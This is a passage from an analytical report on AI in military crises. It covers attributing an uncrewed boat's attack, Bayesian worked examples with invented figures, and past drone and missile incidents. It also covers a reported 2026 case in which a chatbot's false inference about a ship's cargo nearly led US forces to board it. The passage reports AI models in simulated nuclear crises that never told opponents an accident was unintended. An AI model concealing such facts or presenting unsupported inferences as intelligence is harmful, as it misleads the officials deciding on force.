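Zatsepina argues that AI tools are likely to amplify such differences. People decide what a program treats as a threat, a signal or an escalation, and they draw on their own side's doctrine. Suppose American engineers train a program on past crises in which they have labelled every movement of nuclear weapons as preparation for use. If Russia then moves warheads as a warning, the program will classify the movement as preparation for use. Tests based on the same labels would not reveal the mistake, because the program is working as designed. An official who sees only the program's score may not know that it depends on how people chose to label past crises.

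VRYAN is a real example of doctrine shaping a software-based assessment. Its designers chose their data according to a Soviet theory of what had decided the last world war, and the KGB interpreted the results using a Soviet theory of why states attack. The board suspected that Soviet leaders, almost all of them trained as engineers, trusted the figures more because they looked scientific.

Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about AI that Russia uses in nuclear decisions. People bring their doctrines to assessments without software, as the American analysts of 1984 did. A program might even help, since analysts can run it on the same events with American definitions and then Russian ones, and see where the answers differ. Zatsepina acknowledges proposals to use AI to understand an adversary's motives and red lines, but doubts that they would work amid the present mistrust.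 Comparing the program's answers would not require trust between governments, but the analysts would need to know the Russian definitions well enough to write them down.

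## Deciding whether a military action was ordered, delegated or accidental

Beijing says that the boat near the reef malfunctioned. That is one of three explanations American analysts would have to compare:

- *Ordered*: a leader or senior commander decided on this strike at this time.
- *Delegated*: nobody gave a fresh order, but the boat acted within authority it already had, for instance to ram any foreign warship that came within a kilometre.
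- *Malfunction*: the boat did something nobody had authorised, because of a defect, damage, jamming or a mistaken identification.

Each explanation calls for a different response. If Xi ordered the strike, Washington has to change his mind. If the boat attacked under delegated authority, other boats may attack whenever an American ship meets the same conditions, and Xi could stop them by changing their rules. If the boat malfunctioned, others of the same type may share the fault, and American ships can protect themselves most quickly by staying away from them.

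Delegation and malfunction can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the rules let the boat ram a ship that fires on it, and the software mistakes a signal flare for gunfire. The boat followed its program, but nobody meant it to attack a ship that had not fired. Analysts should call this a malfunction, since they want to know what people authorised. They should also assign a small probability to a hacker having taken control of the boat.

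*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper on AI-run cyber operations, treats three findings as independent: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. The same separation is useful at sea. Serial numbers in a boat's wreckage could prove that a Chinese yard built it, but not whether the navy, the coast guard or the maritime militia launched it, or who chose the target.

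Delegation to a machine is a realistic explanation for an attack, since weapons such as the CAPTOR mine already attack without a new order. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes Western programmes as giving machines more of the sensing and coordination while people keep the final decision to use force. Assuming that China divides the work the same way would be mirror-imaging.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

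| Observation | Ordered | Delegated | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness of other forces before the strike | Often raised, in case of reprisals | Usually unchanged | Usually unchanged |
| Communications | A fresh order to the boat or its unit | No fresh order needed | No order; perhaps attempts to call the boat back |
| Target and timing | Useful to the leadership | Fit a rule, such as a distance limit | May make little military sense |
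| Repetition | More attacks, following a plan | More attacks under the same conditions | Usually none, unless other boats share the fault |
| Public response | A prepared statement, perhaps with demands | Delay, then a defence of the rules | Confusion, then withdrawal of similar boats |

The timing of an alert matters a great deal. If Chinese forces raised their readiness the day before the explosion, their leaders may have been expecting a fight. If they did so an hour after it, their leaders may have feared American retaliation, as they would under any of the three explanations.

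Intercepted communications can mislead too. Analysts may detect a burst of encrypted radio traffic without being able to read it, and a commander could have given the order by landline before the boat left port. An intercepted attempt to recall the boat would be stronger evidence, unless the Chinese navy expected the Americans to be listening and staged it.

Repeated attacks normally suggest intent, but they are weaker evidence of it when machines carry them out. If one captain misreads a radar screen, the captain of the next ship is unlikely to make the same mistake that day, but a dozen boats running the same program can all make it when they meet the same conditions.

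The destroyer's own recordings could help analysts test whether the attack was delegated. If American ships had passed within a kilometre of similar boats six times that week without being attacked, it would be hard to believe that the boats were following a simple distance rule. Analysts would then look for what was different about the seventh encounter, such as a sharp turn, a warning shot or the start of jamming.

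### A worked example

Suppose that satellites and intercepts show no wider Chinese alert before the explosion. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of no wider alert | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 20% | 0.2 | 6% |
| Delegated | 50% | 0.7 | 53% |
| Malfunction | 30% | 0.9 | 41% |

To apply Bayes's rule, the analyst multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true. The result is 0.04 for an order, and 0.35 and 0.27 for the other two explanations. Dividing 0.04 by the total, 0.66, gives about a 6% chance that the action was ordered.

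A second analyst agrees about how likely the evidence is under each explanation but starts with 90% for an order and 5% for each of the other two. The products are then 0.18, 0.035 and 0.045, so the probability of an order falls to 69%. In the official vocabulary, the first analyst would call an order "very unlikely" and the second would call it "likely".

The two give the evidence the same weight. Both cut the odds that the action was ordered to roughly a quarter of what they were, so their answers differ only because they started from different odds.

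Beliefs about delegation can greatly change an analyst's initial estimates. A third analyst might agree with the first that a malfunction has a 30% chance, but be certain that China never lets a boat attack without a fresh order. This analyst would add the first analyst's 50% for delegation to the chance of an order, which would then start at 70%. After the same evidence, the third analyst would put the chance of an order at 34%, compared with the first analyst's 6%.

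Public evidence on whether China would delegate military action to software is mixed. The Pentagon found that Chinese uncrewed systems still needed a lot of human input in 2024, which makes delegation less likely. But a military that distrusts its officers might prefer to rely on rules it had written into software. The most useful intelligence on the morning of the explosion could therefore be a year-old recording of an exercise in which Chinese boats lost their radio link, because it would show whether they stopped or carried on.

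The chance of seeing no alert after an order is also open to argument, because leaders who planned to blame a malfunction would have good reason to keep their other forces off alert. If that raised the chance from 0.2 to 0.8, the first analyst would end at about 21%, almost exactly where she began, and the lack of an alert would not have helped her judge whether there was an order.

More evidence may make an accident unlikely without settling whether the attack was ordered or delegated. Suppose a second boat attacks that afternoon, and the first analyst thinks this had a 50% chance of happening if the first attack was ordered, 40% if it was delegated and 5% if it was a malfunction. The probability of delegation rises to 81% and that of an order to about 12%, while that of a malfunction falls to 8%. If she then learns that all the boats received the same software update the night before, she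 might raise the chance of a second attack after a malfunction to 30%. A malfunction would then be about 34% likely, so she would need to know about the update before treating the second attack as proof of intent.

### What a machine's attack communicates

Governments sometimes use force to send a message. In signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s and political scientists later applied to crises, an act carries information only if a government with different intentions would be less likely to do it. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways to make a signal convincing. A government can take an expensive step at once, such as mobilising troops, or it can make a public commitment that would be painful to break.

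Sending a crewed warship close to an opponent puts sailors at risk, which a bluffing government would rather avoid. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China would fight over the reef. If a China willing to fight has a 60% chance of sending the warship, and a bluffing one has a 10% chance, seeing the ship raises the estimate to 72%. An uncrewed boat puts no crew at risk, so a bluffing government would be more willing to send one. If a China willing to fight has an 80% chance of sending the boat, and a bluffing one has a 50% chance, seeing the boat raises the estimate only to 41%. These figures are invented too, but the boat is weaker evidence than the warship whenever removing the crew makes bluffing easier.

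An attack made under delegated authority reflects the risks leaders accepted when they approved the boat's rules, perhaps months before, and they may have changed their minds since. A malfunction reflects no decision to attack, but the other side may still think it was deliberate. UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023), a study from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how weaknesses in AI systems can lead to malfunctions and then to miscalculation between states. If a fault stopped a boat from attacking, American officers might also mistake it for restraint by Beijing.

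A government that ordered the strike may also claim a malfunction, to avoid some of the blame or to see how the United States reacts, so the claim by itself is poor evidence of an accident.

A government may also keep quiet about a real accident, because admitting it would embarrass its armed forces and reveal weaknesses in its software to an enemy. In January 2020 Iran denied for three days that it had shot down a Ukrainian airliner, then admitted that an air-defence crew had done so by mistake. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found that AI models playing national leaders in simulated nuclear crises also never told opponents that an accident was unintended.

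A claim that an action was accidental is more convincing if it comes with something an attacker would not want to give up. Suppose China withdraws every boat of the same model from its navy during the crisis. An analyst might expect this 5% of the time after an order, 20% under delegation and 60% after a malfunction. The analyst who had put the probability of an order at 6% would now put it at 1%, and that of a malfunction at 69%. The analyst who had put the probability of an order at 69% would now put it at 21%, and that of a malfunction at 63%. Both would now consider a malfunction the most likely explanation, although they started with very different estimates.

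### How people respond to accidents involving machines

Officials might retaliate even if they are persuaded that a rival's weapon malfunctioned. For *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts thought retaliation was more deserved when an accident that killed American troops involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than when it involved only human operators.

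The experts may have blamed the rival for deploying an unreliable weapon. In the four years since that finding, officials have become more used to AI and its failures. They might now be more forgiving, or they might think that by 2026 a navy has no excuse for sending out a boat it cannot control.

The same experts were less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence. An American official might therefore hesitate to act on an AI system's judgement that China ordered the attack, but still want to punish China if a Chinese AI system caused it by mistake.

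*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three later experiments on a representative sample of the American public. When a drone killed civilians by mistake, respondents blamed its operator less the more autonomous the drone was. They may have blamed the commanders or the government that sent the drone instead, which would fit the experts' answers, or they may have blamed people less overall. Autonomy had little effect on how reliable they thought the drone was.

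*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to attacks that a government can disown, though it does not involve AI. In the experiment, 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, read about an attack on American forces in Somalia. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and it used either armed force or a cyberattack. The cadets then chose a response from a list that ran from doing nothing to a physical attack on the state.

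| Attack | Share of cadets who escalated |
|---|---|
| Armed attack | 5.0% |
| Cyberattack | 40.7% |
| By the Iranian army | 13.5% |
| By insurgents | 27.5% |

Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but milder. The finding that it is more likely depends heavily on how they measured escalation. They counted a response as escalation if it crossed a threshold, such as answering a cyberattack with physical force. A cadet who wanted to bomb the insurgents regardless of what they did would therefore count as escalating after a cyberattack but as responding in proportion after an armed attack. The researchers point out that this coding leaves less room to escalate after the most open attacks. They also show that the cadets did not choose at random, but this does not rule out that cadets preferred the same response whatever the attack.

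The evidence for the second half is firmer. When the Iranian army carried out the attack, 27% of the cadets chose a physical attack on Iran. When insurgents sponsored by Iran carried it out, only 7% chose one, although 71% of the cadets in that group thought Iran's ties to the insurgents were strong. A government may therefore gain some protection from denying an attack, even if most people doubt the denial.

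Williamson's *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* found something similar in experiments across three surveys of Americans, involving attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. According to Sukin and Hedgecock's summary, people blamed a state less when it used a proxy, but were just as keen to use force against the proxy as against the state.

By analogy, an American public told that the boat acted by itself might support sinking the other boats but oppose bombing the port they came from. The analogy is loose, because insurgents have their own aims and can defy a sponsor, while the boat belongs to the Chinese state. Also, most of the cadets were still up to two years from becoming junior officers, and a president would hear from much more experienced people.

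Having no crew on board can also change the risks each side will take. AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* reported a 2016 Center for a New American Security survey in which 71% of respondents would shoot down an adversary's drone over disputed territory, against 58% for a piloted aircraft. Losing a drone may also provoke a milder reply. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he said might have killed 150 people, because he thought this out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. But the destroyer in the reef case had a crew, and several of them died, so the same restraint might not apply.

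Most of these studies questioned only Americans. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues) also surveyed people in China, Brazil and Germany. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support for autonomous weapons similarly in all four countries, and Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall. The study did not ask Chinese respondents how they would react if an American machine killed Chinese sailors, which an American official would want to know if the roles at the reef were reversed.

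### Drone incidents between nuclear powers

Real incidents suggest that the three explanations can overlap. On March 14, 2023, two Russian fighters harassed an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it, and one hit its propeller, forcing the Americans to bring it down in the water. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the next day that the Russians had meant to intercept the drone and behave aggressively, but that he did not yet know whether they had meant to hit it. The pilots may have harassed the drone on orders and hit it by accident.

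Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control in a sharp manoeuvre. The United States then released video from the drone. Within days, the Russian defence ministry nominated the pilots for awards. The nominations suggest that the pilots' superiors approved of the interception, but they do not show that anyone had ordered a collision, since a ministry may reward pilots for a result it did not plan.

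A claim of accident can also be partly true. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, Beijing said that it was a civilian weather craft and that winds had blown it off course. American officials rejected this, and a fighter shot it down on February 4. Officials still called it a surveillance balloon, but some later told reporters that winds might have carried it away from a planned route near Guam and Hawaii. Beijing may therefore have told the truth about the balloon's course even if it lied about its purpose.

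The clearest case of a nuclear power blaming a malfunction for firing on another came in 2022. On March 9, India accidentally fired an unarmed supersonic cruise missile more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan, damaging property but killing nobody. India said nothing publicly for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately and asked for a joint investigation, but did not retaliate. In August, India announced that three officers had failed to follow procedures, and dismissed them. Its first account of the cause was therefore wrong or at least incomplete, even though the launch was an accident.

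An accident can be harder to believe when more machines are involved. On the night of September 9, 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Poland has no nuclear weapons, but three of its NATO allies do. Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course. Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, but Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, said it was not.

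Russia launched more than 400 drones that night, by Ukraine's count. Jamming can mislead many drones at once, so 20 could have reached Poland by accident even if drones rarely stray that far. If each drone had strayed independently, at an invented rate of one in 200, only about two would have reached Poland, and the chance of 20 would be practically zero. Analysts could test the Belarusian account by mapping where each drone changed course and where jammers were operating.

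India and Pakistan used large numbers of drones against each other in May 2025. India said Pakistan had sent several hundred over the border in one night, while Pakistan's defence minister denied an earlier wave of attacks. India had already openly struck targets in Pakistan, so the drones raised less doubt about intent than a single unexplained explosion would.

None of these incidents led to a publicly known nuclear alert, and governments repeatedly found ways to limit their responses. That is only modestly reassuring for the reef case. Apart from the fighting between India and Pakistan, the incidents killed nobody, and a government finds it easier to wait for the facts when none of its sailors have died. There is also no public evidence that learned software chose to attack in any of them.

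### Asking the rival

The simplest way to find out whether China ordered the attack is to ask its government. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long message from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. The next year, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. Later agreements committed them to tell each other quickly about certain nuclear accidents, and in 1987 they agreed to open centres that exchange notifications around the clock.

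Communication with Beijing has been less dependable than with Moscow. The Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry have had a telephone link since 2008, but the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, on the day the United States shot down the balloon. Austin spoke to the Russian defence minister within a day of the collision over the Black Sea, even though Russia was at war in Ukraine.

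China's reluctance to answer crisis hotlines probably has at least two causes. Chinese officers have little freedom to speak to a foreign military before the Party has settled on a position, so a call in the first hour may come before anyone is allowed to answer it. Some Chinese strategists also think that reliable hotlines would encourage the United States to patrol close to China by making such patrols seem safer. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up new military channels to prevent and calm incidents. The agreement alone does not show whether China would answer a call after a real collision.

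Even an official who answered the call at once might not know what had happened. The boat's unit would have to report to the fleet, and the fleet to Beijing, and each could have reasons to hide a mistake. Software failures take particularly long to explain. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that after the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy first blamed the crew, and later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Beijing is similarly unlikely to know by morning why its boat acted as it did.

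An honest early answer may therefore be wrong. If China first says a sailor steered the boat by mistake, and two days later says the software failed, American officials may take the correction for a lie. Beijing could reduce that risk by initially saying only what it knows, for example that no one in the leadership ordered an attack and that the fleet has told all similar boats to stop.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the policy researcher Chris Meserole's view that an AI accident would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate once the other side took it for aggression. The paper argues that states need to agree on ways to communicate before they deploy autonomous weapons. That order seems right, since governments would struggle to negotiate a procedure while each suspected the other of starting a war. Meserole's prediction is less certain,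 because India and Pakistan contained the missile accident without a quick explanation.

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which states would share information about their deployment of military systems that use machine learning. He models it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose ships had been shadowing one another at close range and sometimes colliding. That agreement required the ships to keep clear, stop simulating attacks on each other and signal dangerous manoeuvres. Naval officers from both sides also met every year to review incidents. Horowitz suggests that a new agreement could build on existing talks between the United States and China about maritime incidents.

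Some of the old rules would carry over easily. Two navies could agree on how far an uncrewed boat must stay from a crewed ship, which radio signal means it must turn away, and whom to call if it does not. A boat that failed to turn away after the signal would have broken a clear rule. American officers could then act against it sooner and with less argument about who was at fault, though the breach would not prove that anyone had ordered an attack.

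Other rules would be hard to enforce. A light showing that a boat was under autonomous control would be useful in a crisis, but neither side could check that the other's lights were accurate. Governments would also hesitate to explain how their boats choose targets or what confuses them, because an enemy could use that information to fool or avoid the boats.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts in a 2026 paper that rapid technical change and the wish to keep options open can hinder agreements on AI and nuclear weapons, but considers such obstacles "frequently overstated". It argues that armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement would not become obsolete as fast as the software does. This argument is stronger for training and procedures than for a boat's behaviour, which a software update can change overnight. The paper also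 notes that the arrangements for managing nuclear risks have weakened, and that this year's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without a consensus document. An incidents agreement would at least require less than a treaty that limits weapons.

An agreement could also make China's account easier to check. Each day, the two navies could exchange hashes of their boats' control logs, which would reveal nothing about the contents. After an incident, China could release the log itself, and the Americans could confirm that nobody had rewritten it since the exchange. They would still have to trust that the boat had recorded events correctly. The log on shore might also stop when the destroyer's jamming cut the radio link. The record of the last few minutes would then exist only on a damaged memory chip in American hands, and reading it might require an encryption key that only China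 has.

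## Checking intelligence that AI helped to produce

The analysts trying to explain the explosion near the reef would probably use AI themselves to translate intercepted messages, search satellite images and draft reports. Any mistake the AI made could reach a president as American intelligence. Something similar seems to have happened in spring 2026, when US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

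### The Chinese ship

CNN broke the story on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to the article, a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, which runs American special forces in that region. Schuler (2026) describes the sequence of events in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard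 intelligence report, and the format apparently made it look like any other. Officials did not look closely at the underlying intelligence until just before the operation, when they found the error and called off the boarding.

All of this rests on four unnamed sources cited by CNN. The long extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) shows which details only some of them supported. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said that military aircraft were in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". That last claim is a guess, since nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as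 Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*.

Some retellings have added errors. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the analyst discovered the mistake, but CNN credits officials who looked into the analyst's report. The difference matters because if the analyst had caught the error, that would be evidence that checking at the start of the process works.

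Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, did not immediately answer reporters' questions about the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Within days, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Hegseth and Clayton to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that their letter relied on press accounts and referred only to "potential AI-hallucination". Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so he may know more than he can say publicly. No official finding is known to have followed by early December.

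The outline of the story is probably true, since it is specific and the Pentagon would have had an obvious reason to deny it if it were false. That judgment deserves moderate confidence at most, because the four sources may all have learned of the episode from the same internal account.

If the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have faced the same question that Washington faces about the boat. American officials might have explained that they had acted on a chatbot's error, but the Chinese government could not have checked that.

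### Where the checks failed

A shipping manifest lists goods, often vaguely. To say that an item is for a nuclear weapons programme, someone has to infer who wants it and why. A chatbot can state that inference as fluently as it repeats the manifest.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue that calling a language model's false output a mistake is misleading, because designers built these models to produce probable text, which sometimes happens to match reality, and not to seek the truth. This description understates what current systems can do, since many can search documents and check their own work. But readers still can't tell from a sentence's fluency whether it has a source.

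The analyst could have caught the error by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest and the intercepts. Letting AI draft the report removed another chance to notice it, since people sometimes find that the evidence doesn't support a conclusion when they have to explain the reasoning in their own words. The public accounts do not mention a supervisor or second analyst who approved the report before it went out.

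The readers then trusted the format. A properly formatted intelligence report used to signal care because a trained person needed some time to write one. Software can now produce one in seconds, so the format is a much weaker signal of the work behind it.

Commanders also started moving forces before anyone had verified the claim, although a report of such a rare cargo deserved suspicion. Suppose one in a hundred ships that attract an analyst's attention carries nuclear components, and a chatbot reports components on 90% of the ships that carry them and 5% of those that don't. A ship with such a report would have only about a 15% chance of carrying them, or "very unlikely" in the official vocabulary.

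The check that finally worked was reading the underlying intelligence. Public sources don't explain why officials read it when they did. It may have been a routine step before a boarding, or one person may have had doubts.

### A procedure for the next report

Most of the remedies are older than AI. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Feng that preventing a catastrophe requires the traditional discipline of checking information against multiple sources. For a report that could lead to the use of force, that discipline would involve five steps:

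1. *Trace every claim to its original source.* A person opens the manifest or intercept, confirms that it supports the claim, and records its date. A chatbot may cite a document that does not exist, or a real one that says something else.
2. *Separate retrieved facts from inferences.* The report shows which statements come from a document and which ones an analyst or a program concluded.
3. *Mark what AI wrote.* The report names the program and says whether it translated, summarised or inferred. The analyst keeps the questions and answers so that others can inspect them.
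4. *Have someone uninvolved repeat the analysis.* This person receives the original material but not the conclusion, and works without the same chatbot.
5. *Hold action until the other steps are complete.* Forces may prepare, but they do not board or shoot on the strength of the report.

A source's date matters because even a genuine source can be outdated. Early in the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab. Military Times reported that, according to people briefed on preliminary findings who spoke to CNN, Central Command had used old Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. Tracing the claim to the agency's database would not have been enough, because the database itself was out of date. Lawmakers asked whether a human had verified the target. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Shanahan, the former head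 of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that the military had neglected targeting as a career for two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

An invented cargo shows how the second and third steps would change a report:

| Statement | Origin |
|---|---|
| The manifest lists 12 vacuum pumps. | Retrieved from the manifest, and a person has read the entry |
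| The buyer has dealt with a state research institute. | Retrieved by AI from a website, and nobody has checked it |
| The pumps are for a nuclear weapons programme. | Inferred by AI |

A commander who saw the table would know that only the last line justified a boarding, and that this line had the weakest support. A single label on the whole report, such as "prepared with AI", would be much less useful, because readers will ignore the label once most reports carry it.

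The fourth step is worth doing only if the second person is independent. If two people each miss 20% of the chatbot's errors, at random and independently of each other, only 4% get past both. If the second person asks the same chatbot the same question, they may miss nearly all the errors that the first person missed.

Delaying action to check the intelligence may mean losing the opportunity to act. This risk is small for a cargo ship, because at 15 knots it travels only about 170 kilometres in six hours, and aircraft can follow it while analysts work. The risk is far greater for a missile warning, which leaves only minutes. Even preparation carries some risk, since China might notice the aircraft and react, so the checks should start before the forces move.

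Applying all five steps to every report would overwhelm the agencies, but it would be realistic to require them for intelligence that might prompt an attack on a nuclear-armed adversary, a small category that the senators singled out. The senators also wrote that tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No one can promise that, because reports written entirely by people contain errors too.

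### AI in American intelligence, and the rules for it

American agencies adopted these tools early. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) also described the companies competing for their business. Microsoft was offering OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks, although the government still had to accredit it. Primer AI listed two unnamed intelligence agencies as customers for software that searched social media and other sources in 100 languages for early signs of important events. Officials knew the technology had limits. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, advised treating it like a "crazy, drunk friend", a phrase Fortune used in its headline.

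The military uses AI on a larger scale and closer to the fighting. Its Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and helps to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an Army corps using Maven matched, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, Central Command reportedly used Maven to give senior commanders information within minutes that had once taken hours or days. A smaller team also has far fewer people who might notice that a building has become a school.

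In January 2026 Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". Schuler writes that it covers everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and includes a project to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. The Jerusalem Post reports that a memo announcing the strategy promised to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models at all classification levels. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology in classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon had disclosed virtually nothing about the contracts.

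Two existing directives are relevant to the ship report. The one on analytic standards, which sets the likelihood scale, also requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, and to describe how good their sources are. The other, Intelligence Community Directive 206, requires finished analysis to cite its sources so that readers can find and weigh them. An analyst who followed both would have completed most of the first two steps of the procedure. But the directives bind only organisations in the intelligence community, which don't include Special Operations Command Pacific, although military analysts often learn the same standards.

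The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and people to use appropriate judgement. They don't specify who must check AI output against source documents, such as a manifest. CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence community use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

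A framework issued with President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, set a more specific rule. It barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output unless they included a warning to readers. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, a decision the senators criticised. Even if the rule had been in force, it might not have stopped the ship report, because the analyst could have said that the report rested on signals intelligence as well as AI.

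The Pentagon also has few people to enforce its principles. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Even a presidential order can take time to reach the people using the tools. The Wall Street Journal reported in *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) that the military used Anthropic's tools in a major air attack on Iran within hours of Trump's announcement that the government would stop using them.

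Supporters of the strategy argue that caution is risky too. Officials told CNN that the United States can't risk falling behind in case it has to fight China or another adversary that uses AI to stay ahead. That is a good reason to process intelligence faster, but not to skip the manifest, since reading one takes minutes and boarding the wrong ship could start such a war.

### Do trained people trust machines too much?

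All these checks depend on people who are willing to disagree with a machine. Kahn and colleagues tested that willingness in 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people aged 25 or under, with some university education, from a 2022 survey of the public in nine countries.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI program or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

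The study measured automation bias by how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. It also measured algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice from a program. Both measures used only the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same error when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
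| Did not follow correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets were thus less than half as likely to make an error by following the AI. Their training may be the reason, but the experiment cannot show that, since cadets differ from the public in many other ways. For instance, they correctly identified 77% of the aircraft during practice, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the gap remains in the adjusted figures, which account for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

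The figures for aversion are harder to interpret. They are based on 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. If so, people who were right from the start and kept their answer count as averse, and the true rate of aversion is much lower. Kahn and colleagues caution that the measure can't separate distrust of the program from confidence in one's own answer.

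Aversion to automated systems can be deadly. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. By one account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested (8.5% of rounds) than when its testing was described as still under way (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which would be sensible outside the laboratory, but in the experiment the tested adviser was no more likely to be right. Trained people may therefore be especially open to false signs of quality, such as the standard format of the ship report.

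The results are only mildly reassuring about intelligence analysts. Cadets are students, and recognising a wing shape is much simpler than judging what a cargo is for. The participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while the analyst in the ship case apparently started by asking the chatbot. Agencies could copy the experiment by having analysts write down a provisional judgement before consulting a chatbot. The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it.

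Better software may not solve the problem, because people check less when a machine is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a program makes 50 false statements in every 1,000, and wary reviewers catch 90% of them, leaving five. If a newer version makes only five, a tenth as many, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch 20%, four remain and the reports have hardly improved.

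Managers could test for this by planting known errors in practice reports. They would need to plant many, because a reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 might still miss as many as one in seven over a longer period.

### Synthetic foresight

Generative AI can also write detailed accounts of how a crisis might develop. Critics call this "synthetic foresight" and argue that it can distort officials' sense of risk even when every fact in the accounts is correct.

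The argument starts from forecasting and foresight, which planners have usually kept apart. Forecasting uses evidence to estimate how likely an event is, while foresight means imagining a range of futures, including improbable ones, to prepare for surprises. A language model can do both in one document, so a reader may mistake an imagined scenario for a prediction.

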